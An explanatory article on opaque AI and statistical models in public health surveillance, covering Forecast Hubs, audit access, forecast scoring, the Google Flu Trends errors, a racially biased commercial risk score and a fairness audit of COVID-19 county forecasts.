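# Opaque AI in public health surveillance and the detection of manipulation and bias

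## How AI enters public health surveillance and what can stay hidden

Public health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health data so that authorities can act on it. Health departments use it to find outbreaks, track known diseases and plan for hospital beds and staff. Statistical models and AI systems now do part of this work. They search incoming reports for unusual patterns and forecast the weeks ahead.

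Officials who use AI forecasts often cannot inspect the data, the model or its history, so a skewed or altered forecast may look like an ordinary one. Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie (2025) reviewed 67 studies in *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance*. They found earlier detection among the main benefits of AI, and biased data and "black box" models among the main difficulties.

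### Where the data come from

The traditional source of surveillance data is the case report. When a doctor or laboratory confirms a disease on the official list, the clinic or laboratory sends the details to the health department. In the United States, state law requires this. Health departments then voluntarily pass the cases, without patients' identities, to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, as its *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* explains. CSTE's *Nationally Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*, a page from the association of US state epidemiologists, puts the volume at nearly 3 million case reports a year, covering 120 diseases.

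Emergency-visit data arrive faster but are less certain, because hospitals often send them before any test confirms a disease. The data include the patient's chief complaint (the reason the patient gives for coming), diagnosis codes, some patient characteristics and the location. Monitoring these data is called syndromic surveillance because it follows symptoms. According to CDC's *About NSSP*, 85% of US emergency departments take part in the national programme, and analysts can use the data within 24 hours of a visit.

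A third source is the open web. The World Health Organization leads Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that gathers news and other public information about possible health threats. More than 110 countries use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. In Ghana, health, veterinary, environmental and disaster agencies scan the media together and verify what they find (EIOS newsletter, 2025). In *Predicting pandemics, predicting people*, Adam, Osmaan and colleagues (2026) treat web and symptom signals as reasons to investigate and warn against using them in place of confirmed data.

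### What AI does on the way to a decision

Surveillance data follows a similar path whatever its source. Reports become rows in a dataset, a model processes the dataset and produces an alert or a forecast, and officials decide what to do. AI can enter at any of these steps, though a third of the US state health agencies profiled in ASTHO's *The State of AI in Public Health* report using no AI.

NewsScape, a CDC tool, uses large language models to extract key facts from news stories. It can process about 8,000 articles a day, according to CDC's *Using AI To Improve Public Health Efficiency and Response Readiness*.

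Another CDC tool, Clinical Narratives, turns doctors' free-text notes into structured data on diagnoses, medications and symptoms. Older software did this with word lists and hand-written rules. *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* explains that people can read such rules, but the rules miss colloquial phrases and handle negations such as "no fever" poorly.

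The national emergency-visit programme uses machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples, to find patterns that may indicate an outbreak. CDC credits it with faster detection and response.

*Chronos-2* (2026) presents a general-purpose AI model for forecasting time series. Its developers tested it on RespiCast, the European platform for respiratory disease forecasts, and concluded that such models can complement specialised ones, particularly where expert teams are scarce.

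TowerScout searches satellite images for cooling towers, which can harbour the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. Investigators use the results to decide where to look first. According to CDC, searching an area now takes five minutes instead of four hours.

The agency's figures for NewsScape, Clinical Narratives and TowerScout are based on unpublished internal studies, so outsiders cannot check them. Errors in early steps also affect later ones. If the software that reads clinical notes misses a symptom, the dataset lacks it and the forecast does not account for it. An official who sees only the forecast has no sign of the error.

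### Forecast Hubs

Many disease forecasts reach authorities through Forecast Hubs, public repositories where many teams submit forecasts of the same disease figures in one format. CDC launched an early version, the FluSight challenge, in 2013, and the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub followed in April 2020. *modelimportance* (2026), a paper on software for measuring what each model contributes, reports 31 hubs as of March 2026, including some for training and model development.

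*Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes how a modelling hub works. An administrator defines the task, such as forecasting weekly flu admissions, and opens a submission round, often once a week. Each team uploads one file per model, and software checks the format. Once the real figures arrive, analysts can compare them with the forecasts. The hub typically stores the files in a version-controlled repository, which keeps earlier versions. However, the modelling teams maintain their own code, so the hub's archive shows what each team forecast but not necessarily how the team produced it.

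Hubs usually combine the submitted forecasts into a single forecast, called an ensemble. Ensembles have outperformed individual models in many outbreaks, and they depend less on any one team's assumptions.

CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) is a typical forecast. Twenty-nine groups, including a Google AI team, contributed 37 forecasts. The ensemble forecast was between 4,100 and 24,000 new US flu admissions in the week ending February 28. CDC cautioned that accuracy had dropped during rapid changes that season, and it listed 26 states where fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week. The range reflects the uncertainty, but it is so wide that few readers would have found it strange if somebody had cut both ends by a fifth, to 3,280 and 19,200.

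### Secrecy, complexity and missing records

A black box is a system whose users cannot see how it turns inputs into outputs, though the inputs and outputs themselves may be visible. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) lists several causes, including deliberate concealment, users' lack of technical knowledge and the size of the model. In surveillance, it helps to distinguish secrecy, complexity and missing records because they have different remedies.

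Secrecy means the owner will not show the model or its data, though the owner can end it at any time by granting access. The best-known case is Google Flu Trends, a discontinued service that estimated flu levels from web searches. Secrecy is also common in routine tools. *Advocating the potential of artificial intelligence for syndrome discovery in syndromic surveillance*, a review of the field, found that the most common AI approach sorts English chief complaints into respiratory syndromes, using private data and closed code. Some secrecy is justified because outbreak records contain confidential patient details.

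Some models are too complex for anyone to follow, even when nothing about them is hidden. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens with decision trees. A single tree makes a prediction about a patient through a series of checks, such as whether cholesterol is above some level, and anyone can trace the steps. But single trees are unstable, because a slightly different sample of patients may produce a very different tree. Analysts therefore grow many trees on resampled data and average the results. This improves accuracy, but there is no longer a single path to the prediction that a person can trace.

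Large neural networks are even harder to explain. Hatherley and colleagues use the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot explain how the training data led to the model's parameters (the numbers it learned). Inference opacity means that they cannot explain why a given input leads to a given output. Publishing a model's millions of parameters does not remove either kind of opacity.

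Forecasters may not keep the data or the model version behind a forecast, even if the model is simple and its code is public. Agencies correct their figures as late reports come in, and if the new values overwrite the old, nobody can recover the data the model originally received. A forecast is traceable if people can later reconstruct its data, model version and processing steps. Forecasters have to save these records when they make the forecast, because gaining access to the system later won't restore deleted files.

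Auditors distinguish between kinds of access to an AI system. Black-box access lets them only feed a model inputs and see its outputs, while white-box access lets them inspect its code, parameters and internal computation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and details of how the developer built and deployed the system. The paper also includes source code in this category, as usage varies. Outside-the-box access is the closest match to the records that surveillance needs.

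Researchers disagree somewhat about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields direct evidence of how the system behaves. It also notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but stress their limits. There are too many possible inputs to test, so queries miss rare failures, and a developer who knows the tests can tailor the model's answers to them. These positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. A health department that receives only a finished forecast lacks even black-box access, because it cannot query the model.

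### Manipulation, bias and ordinary error

Manipulation is a deliberate change to data, a model or its output, meant to alter what the health authority believes or does. Bias is systematic error and can be unintentional. It may run in one direction, or be larger for some groups or places than for others. All other error is ordinary error. Even a sound model with sound data will sometimes estimate too high and sometimes too low, because epidemics are uncertain.

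An agency judges ordinary error by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes, since one bad week proves little. To check for bias, it breaks down the same comparison by direction of error, place and group. If a forecast is 20 admissions too high for a city and 20 too low for the countryside, the errors cancel out and the regional total is exactly right. Adam and colleagues make the general point that a model can be accurate overall and still unreliable for marginalised groups, where missed cases may mean missed outbreaks.

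Neither comparison is well suited to detecting manipulation. A person who alters a forecast can change only the week that matters, and one altered week in thirty hardly moves a season's average. The agency needs custody records that show who changed which file and when, and whether the published number is the one the approved model produced.

An invented example shows how much depends on such records. A region's hospitals admit 200 flu patients every week. The health department uses the simplest possible model, which forecasts that next week's admissions will equal the latest weekly count in the dataset. The published forecast is 160. It could have come about in any of these ways:

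- A fifth of the reports arrive late. On forecast day the dataset holds 160 admissions, and the model repeats the figure.
- Hospitals conceal a fifth of their admissions. The dataset again holds 160, and the other 40 never arrive.
- Somebody alters the model so that it multiplies its output by 0.8. The dataset holds all 200 admissions, and 0.8 × 200 = 160.

| Record | Late reports | Concealed admissions | Altered model |
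|---|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Dataset as it stood on forecast day | 160 | 160 | 200 |
| Same week in the dataset a month later | 200 | 160 | 200 |
| Hospitals' own admission registers | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Approved model, rerun on forecast-day data | 160 | 160 | 200 |

The department can identify late reports if it kept a data snapshot, a stored copy of the dataset as it stood on a given date, because only late reports make the count for the same week rise from 160 to 200. If admissions were concealed, the count stays at 160, just as it would if there had really been 160 admissions, so the department has to check the hospital registers. It can detect the altered model by rerunning the approved version on the stored data, which gives 200. With a model this crude, an alert official might also notice the gap between 200 in the data and 160 in the forecast, but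 with a realistic model the gap would prove nothing, since a sound model may well predict a fall.

Missing records make the rerun permanently impossible, and secrecy prevents it for as long as the owner refuses access. A complex model can still be rerun, because a technician can run a neural network without understanding it. Complexity becomes an obstacle when the approved model has itself learned to forecast too low, because the rerun then returns the same 160 and somebody has to find out why.

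The records show where the number changed, but not whether anyone meant to mislead. Hospitals may delay reports on purpose, and a factor of 0.8 may be a well-meant correction that nobody documented. Officials still need to know where the number changed to fix the problem. An official who assumes late reporting might multiply the forecast by 1.25, which gives the correct 200 in all three cases. But if the cause was an altered model and somebody later restores it, the same correction gives 250.

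### How forecasts with ranges are scored

Most hubs collect more than a single number for each forecast. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes the format of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where teams reported 23 quantiles. If a team's 0.9 quantile is 100, the team gives a 90% chance to an outcome of 100 or less. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are the ends of an 80% interval.

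The pinball loss measures how far a quantile missed. For quantile level t, forecast f and outcome y, the loss is:

- t(y − f) when y is at or above f;
- (1 − t)(f − y) when y is below f.

With t = 0.9 and f = 100, an outcome of 120 gives a penalty of 0.9 × 20 = 18, while an outcome of 80 gives a penalty of 0.1 × 20 = 2. A true 0.9 quantile should lie above the outcome nine times in ten, so the penalty for a forecast that is too low is deliberately nine times as large as for one that is too high by the same amount. Raising f by one unit adds 0.1 to the penalty when the outcome is lower and subtracts 0.9 when it is higher. These effects balance when the outcome has a 90% chance of being lower, so forecasters do best by reporting the quantile they believe in.

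The weighted interval score (WIS) is twice the average pinball loss across all the quantiles, and lower is better. If the forecast is only a median, the WIS is the distance between the median and the outcome. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting with wastewater data, calls the WIS the de facto standard in the field.

Suppose the health department in the example had published a median of 160 with an 80% interval from 130 to 190.

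| Quantile | Forecast | Loss if the recorded outcome is 200 | Loss if the recorded outcome is 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 130 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 9 | 3 |
| **WIS** | | **24** | **4** |

For an outcome of 200, the losses add up to 36. Doubling that and dividing by the three quantiles gives a score of 24. This score consists of 4 for the width of the interval and a penalty of 20 for forecasting too low. Bracher and colleagues recommend looking at these parts separately, because repeated penalties on the same side are a sign of bias. Analysts also check coverage, the share of intervals that contained the outcome, which should be about four in five for 80% intervals. They often rank teams by relative WIS, which compares models pair by pair.

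Choosing a score involves judging which errors matter. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts that were both far below an outcome of 190. One had a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and the other had a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, ranks the wide forecast higher. The WIS, for which lower is better, ranks the closer forecast higher, at 87.8 against 103.9. Bracher and colleagues argue that a hospital planner would have been better off with the closer forecast, but accept that the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single bad miss would have severe consequences.

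Any such score compares the forecast with the recorded outcome, which may differ from the true one. If the model has been altered and the data are complete, the department's forecast scores 24 as soon as the week's figures are in, although no one can tell from the score alone whether the cause is tampering or bad luck. If a fifth of the reports are late every week, the forecast first scores 4, then 24 once the backlog clears. If hospitals go on concealing a fifth of their admissions, its score stays at 4.

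## Investigations of closed systems: Google Flu Trends and a patient risk score

Anyone could check the accuracy of Google Flu Trends because CDC soon published the figures it was meant to estimate. Explaining its errors was much harder because Google never released the full list of search terms behind the estimates. Researchers later investigated a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. They were better able to explain its errors because they had the score's inputs and the patients' later health records.

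### How search counts became flu estimates

CDC's weekly flu figure, the percentage of doctor visits in which the patient has a flu-like illness, used to come out one to two weeks late. In November 2008 Google launched a service that estimated this percentage with a delay of about one day. CDC had never before used a surveillance system based on the public's internet searches, according to CIDRAP's *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity*.

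*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes the method. The team, from Google and CDC, took the 50 million most common US search queries from 2003 to 2008. For each week and place, it divided the count for each query by the total number of searches. A program then tested separately how closely each query tracked CDC's percentages in nine regions. The team kept the 45 best matches because adding more made the estimates worse. The query ranked 81st was "oscar nominations", which is unrelated to flu but rises in the same months.

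The final model had a single input, the share of all searches that used one of the 45 queries. If Q is that share and P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the model is:

logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q)

Here logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), the odds of a flu-like visit. The team fitted β0 and β1 to 1,152 data points, one for each of 128 weeks in nine regions. When the percentages are small and β1 is 1, twice as many flu searches give an estimate about twice as high, whether the searchers are ill or merely worried. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people, or the recall of a popular cold remedy, could cause a false alert. In a test on 42 further weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

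Google Flu Trends used a simple model, and its method was public. But Google withheld the search queries the model used and listed only their topics, such as 11 queries on complications of flu and 8 on cold and flu remedies. Outsiders could download the estimates but could not run the model on their own search data. They had less than black-box access only because Google kept the queries secret.

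### The missed pandemic wave

The first failure came within months, when a new flu strain, H1N1, spread through the United States in spring 2009 and Google's estimates hardly moved. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a study led from New York City's health department, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) estimated how far flu-like illness had risen above its normal seasonal level. Google's model had picked up about 3% of the rise in CDC's national figures and about 2% of the rise in New York City, where the wave was larger than any other epidemic of the decade.

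Google replaced the model in September 2009. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), who worked at Google and CDC, had access to the queries and could look directly for the cause of the original model's errors. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* reports that queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and their symptoms, had made up 48% of that model's search volume. During the pandemic, people searched for these things less than the level of illness would suggest. An outsider could not have found this, because it required the search counts for each query. The new model used about 160 queries instead of about 40, and complications made up only 17% of its volume.

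Cook and colleagues concluded, largely from correlations, that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic, although they also reported that the original model's typical error had tripled. Olson and colleagues objected that correlation only measures whether two series rise and fall together. For example, if the true percentages in three weeks are 2, 4 and 6, and a model estimates 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect even though every estimate is double the true value.

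The correlation also depends on the choice of weeks. For the first pandemic wave, Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of exceptional media attention and found a national correlation of only 0.29. Olson and colleagues counted from late April and found an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.91, even though the model had missed nearly the whole wave.

### Two seasons of overestimates

The replacement model erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and about twice what they should have been in 2012–13. In the worst week, in January 2013, the model estimated flu-like illness at 10.56% of doctor visits, while CDC's figure was 4.52%. *Nature* reported the problem in February 2013, about a year and a half after the run of overestimates began.

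CDC's figures were public throughout, so secrecy does not explain this delay, but the choice of error measure may partly explain it. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), Google's own account of the failure, listed the largest national error before the 2012–13 season as 1.13 percentage points, in the first week of 2012. That was much smaller than the 6.04 points of January 2013, but flu was rare in early 2012, so Google's figure of 2.86% was nearly two-thirds higher than CDC's 1.74%. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues plotted the errors as proportions in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), and the problem was already plain in 2011–12.

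Copeland and colleagues also wrote that they cared mainly about when a season started and peaked, and less about its size. The model did badly on timing as well. By Olson and colleagues' measure, it signalled the start of the 2012–13 season eight weeks early nationally, and *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* notes that it put the peak three weeks late.

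### A pattern that outsiders could measure

The best-known critique is *The Parable of Google Flu*, which Lazer and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2014. They compared two public series, Google's estimates and the CDC's figures, and found a pattern in Google's errors. One week's error helped predict the next week's, and the size and direction of the errors changed with the time of year. Ordinary forecasting error should not be so predictable. A forecaster who knows that the estimate was far too high two weeks ago can expect it to be too high now and subtract part of the difference.

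They also asked whether the service was any better than a very simple forecast. The simplest version in their follow-up study is:

flu(t) = α + β × flu(t − 2)

The first model multiplies CDC's figure from two weeks earlier by one constant and adds another. The second uses figures from several past weeks and adjusts for the time of year. The third combines these official data with Google's estimates and the recent errors in those estimates. The table gives the average size of each model's error, in percentage points of doctor visits, before and after Google revised its model in September 2013.

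| Method | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 | 0.211 |
| Past CDC figures and time of year | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| All of these combined | 0.232 | 0.085 |

Before the revision, estimates based only on old CDC figures would have had about a third less error than Google's. Even figures three weeks old gave better results than Google's service. Adding Google's estimates to the CDC data reduced the error further, so the searches did contain useful information, but Google was mistaken to use them alone. The second column covers only about 30 weeks, and its national differences are not statistically significant. Across CDC's regions, which provide more data, the combined model was significantly better than Google's.

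Comparing a closed model with a simple baseline is an easy check because it requires no access to the model. The comparison can show that a model adds little, but not why. It can also miss manipulation. A very good model can still beat the baseline after somebody has tampered with it, and if hospitals send in false reports, the errors affect both the baseline and the model.

### Three explanations, none of them confirmed

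Lazer and colleagues offered two explanations for the errors. The first was "big data hubris", the assumption that a very large dataset can replace traditional data collection instead of adding to it. Google had searched 50 million queries for matches to 1,152 data points. If one unrelated query in a million matched by chance, there would be 50 false matches, more than the 45 queries in the original model. None of the 45 was plainly unrelated to flu, but queries about high school basketball, a winter sport, ranked in the top 100. Lazer and colleagues concluded that the original model partly detected winter, which would explain why it failed when flu arrived in spring.

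The other explanation was "algorithm dynamics", meaning that Google kept changing its search engine, which changed what people searched for. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as fever now returned possible diagnoses. Lazer told Live Science, in *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, that someone who searched for flu symptoms might then be prompted to search for flu vaccines. Flu searches could therefore increase even if flu cases did not.

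To test this idea, Lazer and colleagues used Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches whose volume rose and fell with a given data series. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. This is suggestive, but the team could not check whether the model used those searches. The tool covered only national data, and it returned none of the sample queries that Google had published.

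Google's explanation, given by Copeland and colleagues, was that heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 season had led worried people to search. Google had software to remove sudden spikes in searches, but had designed it for news stories that faded within three to seven days, and this surge lasted all season. Lazer and colleagues found the explanation weak. Coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 had probably been at least as heavy, and the explanation did not account for the errors of 2011–12. Google's chart of news coverage appeared to begin only in 2010, and the company did not release the data or explain how it had collected them.

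In Google's account, Copeland and colleagues recalculated the estimate for the worst week of January 2013 using the same method retrained on data up to 2012. The result was 8.21% instead of 10.56%, against CDC's 4.52%, so retraining alone would have removed more than a third of the excess. That fits the idea that the link between searches and illness had drifted since 2009, but it does not separate changes in the search engine from changes in people's habits. An investigator would need the counts for each query to do that. Olson and colleagues similarly complained that the undisclosed search terms made it hard to find the cause or recommend a repair.

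### Google's reason for secrecy

Google had a reason to hide the list of queries. When the service launched in 2008, the *New York Times* printed one query that the model used, and Copeland and colleagues report that searches for it rose immediately. They expected that publishing the whole list would distort the estimates and make the service useless.

The readers who tried that query presumably meant no harm, but *The Parable of Google Flu* warned of people who would. Political campaigns and companies had already learned to make a candidate or product appear popular on Twitter, because they knew journalists were watching. Lazer and colleagues argued that the better such monitoring becomes, the more tempting it is to manipulate. They saw no sign that anyone had manipulated Google Flu Trends. But a model based on search counts would have been an easy target for someone who knew the queries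 and could generate enough searches.

Secrecy is therefore reasonable when the alternative is publishing the list of queries. The argument would even have applied to the retired 2008 model, because 11 of its queries carried over to the new model and made up half of the new model's search volume. It is a much weaker reason to refuse access to an auditor who agrees to keep the list confidential. It also doesn't apply to the news data, or to the summary figures that Lazer and colleagues said Google could have released without endangering privacy.

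### Revisions, mislabelled files and the end of the service

For the 2013–14 season, Google announced that it would use a measure of news coverage to dampen surges in searches and would adopt ElasticNet, a statistical method that weights each query separately and shrinks the weights to avoid chance matches. The errors became smaller, but Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates were too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks and that the estimated peak was about 30% above CDC's. They could not tell whether Google had improved the link between searches and illness or had merely lowered all the numbers.

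Lazer and colleagues also found that Google's published files, which showed what each version of the model would have estimated in earlier years, did not match the estimates on its main page. For 20 September 2009, the main page gave 4.254% and the file for the 2009 model gave 1.458%. The team eventually found an old copy of Google's website in the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages. The copy showed that the file labelled as the 2009 model contained results from the 2008 model. The team could not explain a similar mismatch for the 2013 model. They tried to contact Google through a feedback form, a general contact address and the researchers who wrote its paper, but got no answer.

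Google's accounts of the model's history are also hard to reconcile. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year. Copeland and colleagues wrote in 2013 that it had not, because the 2009 model had been working well. In 2014 Google wrote that it had retrained the original model once a year and that the 2013–14 version still used the original method, without mentioning ElasticNet. Google Flu Trends therefore failed the standard of traceability, because an outsider could not rely on any of these statements to match an estimate to a model version.

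For the 2014–15 flu season, Google introduced a US model that learned continuously from official flu data, much as its critics had recommended. It closed the public site in August 2015. Google said in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would support institutions specialising in infectious disease research instead of maintaining its own website. The recipients of its search data included Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and CDC, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Google Flu Trends site shuts down*. Google left its past estimates online for others to study.

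In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) tested a rule that anyone can apply, which predicts that the percentage of doctor visits related to flu will stay the same as the latest figure. This rule forecast flu more accurately than Google Flu Trends. The comparison ran from March 2007 to August 2015 and included all of Google's updates (*One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, Behavioral Scientist).

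The result is stronger evidence that Google's model was poor than that the rule is good. The rule repeats the last figure, so it can never predict a rise. It also ignores the time of year, although unusually high flu in November often means a bad winter. *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* adds a version that repeats the latest change. If the last two figures were 3% and 4%, the original rule predicts 4% and the new one predicts 5%. Such rules are useful for checking a closed model because an official can work them out by hand and nobody can hide anything in them.

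### A risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

The second investigation is about care management programmes, through which US health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide who needs them most. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. The case matters for surveillance because the researchers traced a bias in a proprietary product to its source. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, by Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues (2026), cites the case as an example of bias that past healthcare data can introduce into public health models.

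In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used risk score at a large academic hospital. They had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. For each patient they knew the score, the insurance data used to calculate it, and the later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. They also knew the model's target, the quantity it was trained to predict. Their analysis did not require the model's code or parameters, and they had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished.

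They began by comparing patients who had the same score and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

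The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model did not use race as an input, so the researchers looked at its target. It predicted each patient's total healthcare costs for the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found almost no bias. The formal test is the same for cost and for illness. A score is unbiased in this sense if

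E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

which means that patients with the same score R have the same average outcome Y, whatever their race. The equation roughly held when Y was cost, and it failed when Y was the number of chronic conditions.

The two outcomes differ because Black patients received less care for the same illness. Their care cost $1,801 less per year on average than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including difficulty reaching a clinic, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Cost was a proxy target, an easily measured substitute for how ill patients are. Whatever the causes of the gap, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

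The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
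| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The three models captured fairly similar amounts of cost and illness, but the share of Black patients among those selected nearly doubled from the first to the last. This experiment is the strongest part of the study because it shows that changing the target changes who gets selected, while the other comparisons show only that the bias is consistent with the choice of target.

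Human review is of limited use if reviewers don't know which way the score is wrong. Doctors made the final decisions on many patients and could see further information from the medical records, but they did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was well within chance.

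When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed only the model's target, to one that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They had tested the change only on stored data and still had to build it into a product.

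The public record does not show when the bias began. The study's earliest scores date from 2013, and an early version of the study, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), appeared in conference proceedings in January 2019. The bias therefore existed for about six years, and possibly longer, before anyone published an account of it.

### Proxy targets in disease forecasts

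Disease forecasts also have proxy targets. Google Flu Trends estimated doctor visits, and many hub forecasts predict hospital admissions, because agencies can count these but not every infection. These counts depend on who seeks care, which can change. Cook and colleagues point to evidence that people with mild illness went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic.

In a hypothetical example, two districts each have 100 people with flu, but half see a doctor in the first district and only a quarter do in the second. A perfect forecast of doctor visits would be 50 for the first and 25 for the second. Officials who distribute medicine according to this forecast would send twice as much to the first district, although the need is equal. The forecast would still get an excellent score every week because it is scored against doctor visits. An auditor could break down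 its errors by place using published forecasts alone, but this would not reveal the problem either. To detect it, the department would need an independent measure of illness, such as a household survey or a blood-test study, just as Obermeyer and colleagues needed diagnoses and laboratory results.

### Faults that nobody has published

The errors in these two systems could be found because there were data to check the outputs against. CDC independently measured what Google was estimating, and a hospital held both the risk scores and the patients' medical records. A closed system without such a comparison could have equally large errors that are never reported in a journal. The published cases therefore do not show how many faults remain undiscovered.

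Openness alone may not have prevented these faults. Google's engineers had the queries, the code and CDC's figures, yet the overestimates continued for two seasons. Predicting cost was standard and openly known practice in the industry, and a Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten widely used risk models even judged accuracy by how well the models predicted cost. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data after outsiders told it what to compare. Access would probably have settled the dispute over Google's errors much sooner, but somebody still had to think of the right comparison and have a reason to make it.

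Neither investigation found evidence of deliberate manipulation. Each system's errors were large and mostly in one direction for a long time, so counts and averages were enough to expose them.

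## Audits of published forecasts for uneven errors

Forecast Hubs and health departments publish their figures, so anyone can check whether forecasts are worse for some places than for others without access to the models. *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) did this for forecasts of new cases. Errors tended to be larger in rural counties and in counties with larger Hispanic populations. They tended to be smaller where more residents were Asian and very slightly smaller where more were Black.

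### How the audit worked

Abrar and colleagues audited weekly forecasts that 36 teams made for 3,067 counties between July 2020 and October 2022. They averaged the pinball loss, the penalty for a missed quantile, over the seven quantiles that teams submitted. They then divided the result by the county's population, because an error of 100 cases matters more in a county of 20,000 people than in one of 2 million.

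Ideally they would have compared forecast and actual cases for each ethnic group. That was impossible because many counties had no complete case data by race and ethnicity, and the teams had forecast only totals. The researchers instead used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor when the others stay the same. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected √error) = α + β1 × Black share + β2 × Hispanic share + β3 × Asian share + controls

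The shares describe the county's population, with White residents as the reference group. The controls include the state, the share of residents aged 65 or over, the prevalence of illnesses such as asthma and obesity, the phase of the pandemic and the forecast horizon (how far ahead the forecast looks). They also include the type of model and whether it used mobility data (records of people's movements, mostly from phones). A second regression replaced the population shares with three levels of urbanisation. Because a few errors were very large, the team dropped the largest 1% and took the square root of the rest.

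### Reading the results

| Group | Factor for the square root of the error | Change if the group's share is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.216 | +2.0% |
| Black | 0.976 | −0.2% |
| Asian | 0.515 | −6.4% |

The paper describes the factor of 1.216 as a 21.6% larger error for every 1% increase in the Hispanic population. At that rate, the square root of the error in a half-Hispanic county would be more than 17,000 times that in a similar all-White county. The factor makes sense if the shares run from 0 to 1, so that it compares an entirely Hispanic county with an entirely White one. For a difference of 10 percentage points, the factor is then 1.216 to the power of 0.1, or about 1.02, which makes the square root of the error about 2% larger and the error itself about 4% larger.

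The large Asian factor relies on a comparison with an all-Asian county, which extends the trend far beyond the data. The median county is only 0.7% Asian, and two-thirds of counties are less than 1% Asian. The direction is still surprising, because minority groups often had less access to testing, and poorer data might be expected to produce worse forecasts for all of them. Abrar and colleagues suggest that the Asian and Black populations may have had better data or simpler patterns of spread, but they did not test either idea.

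Errors differed modestly by urbanisation. The square root of the error was 6.5% larger in small towns and rural areas than in large metropolitan areas, and 2.7% larger in small and medium-sized cities than in large metropolitan areas.

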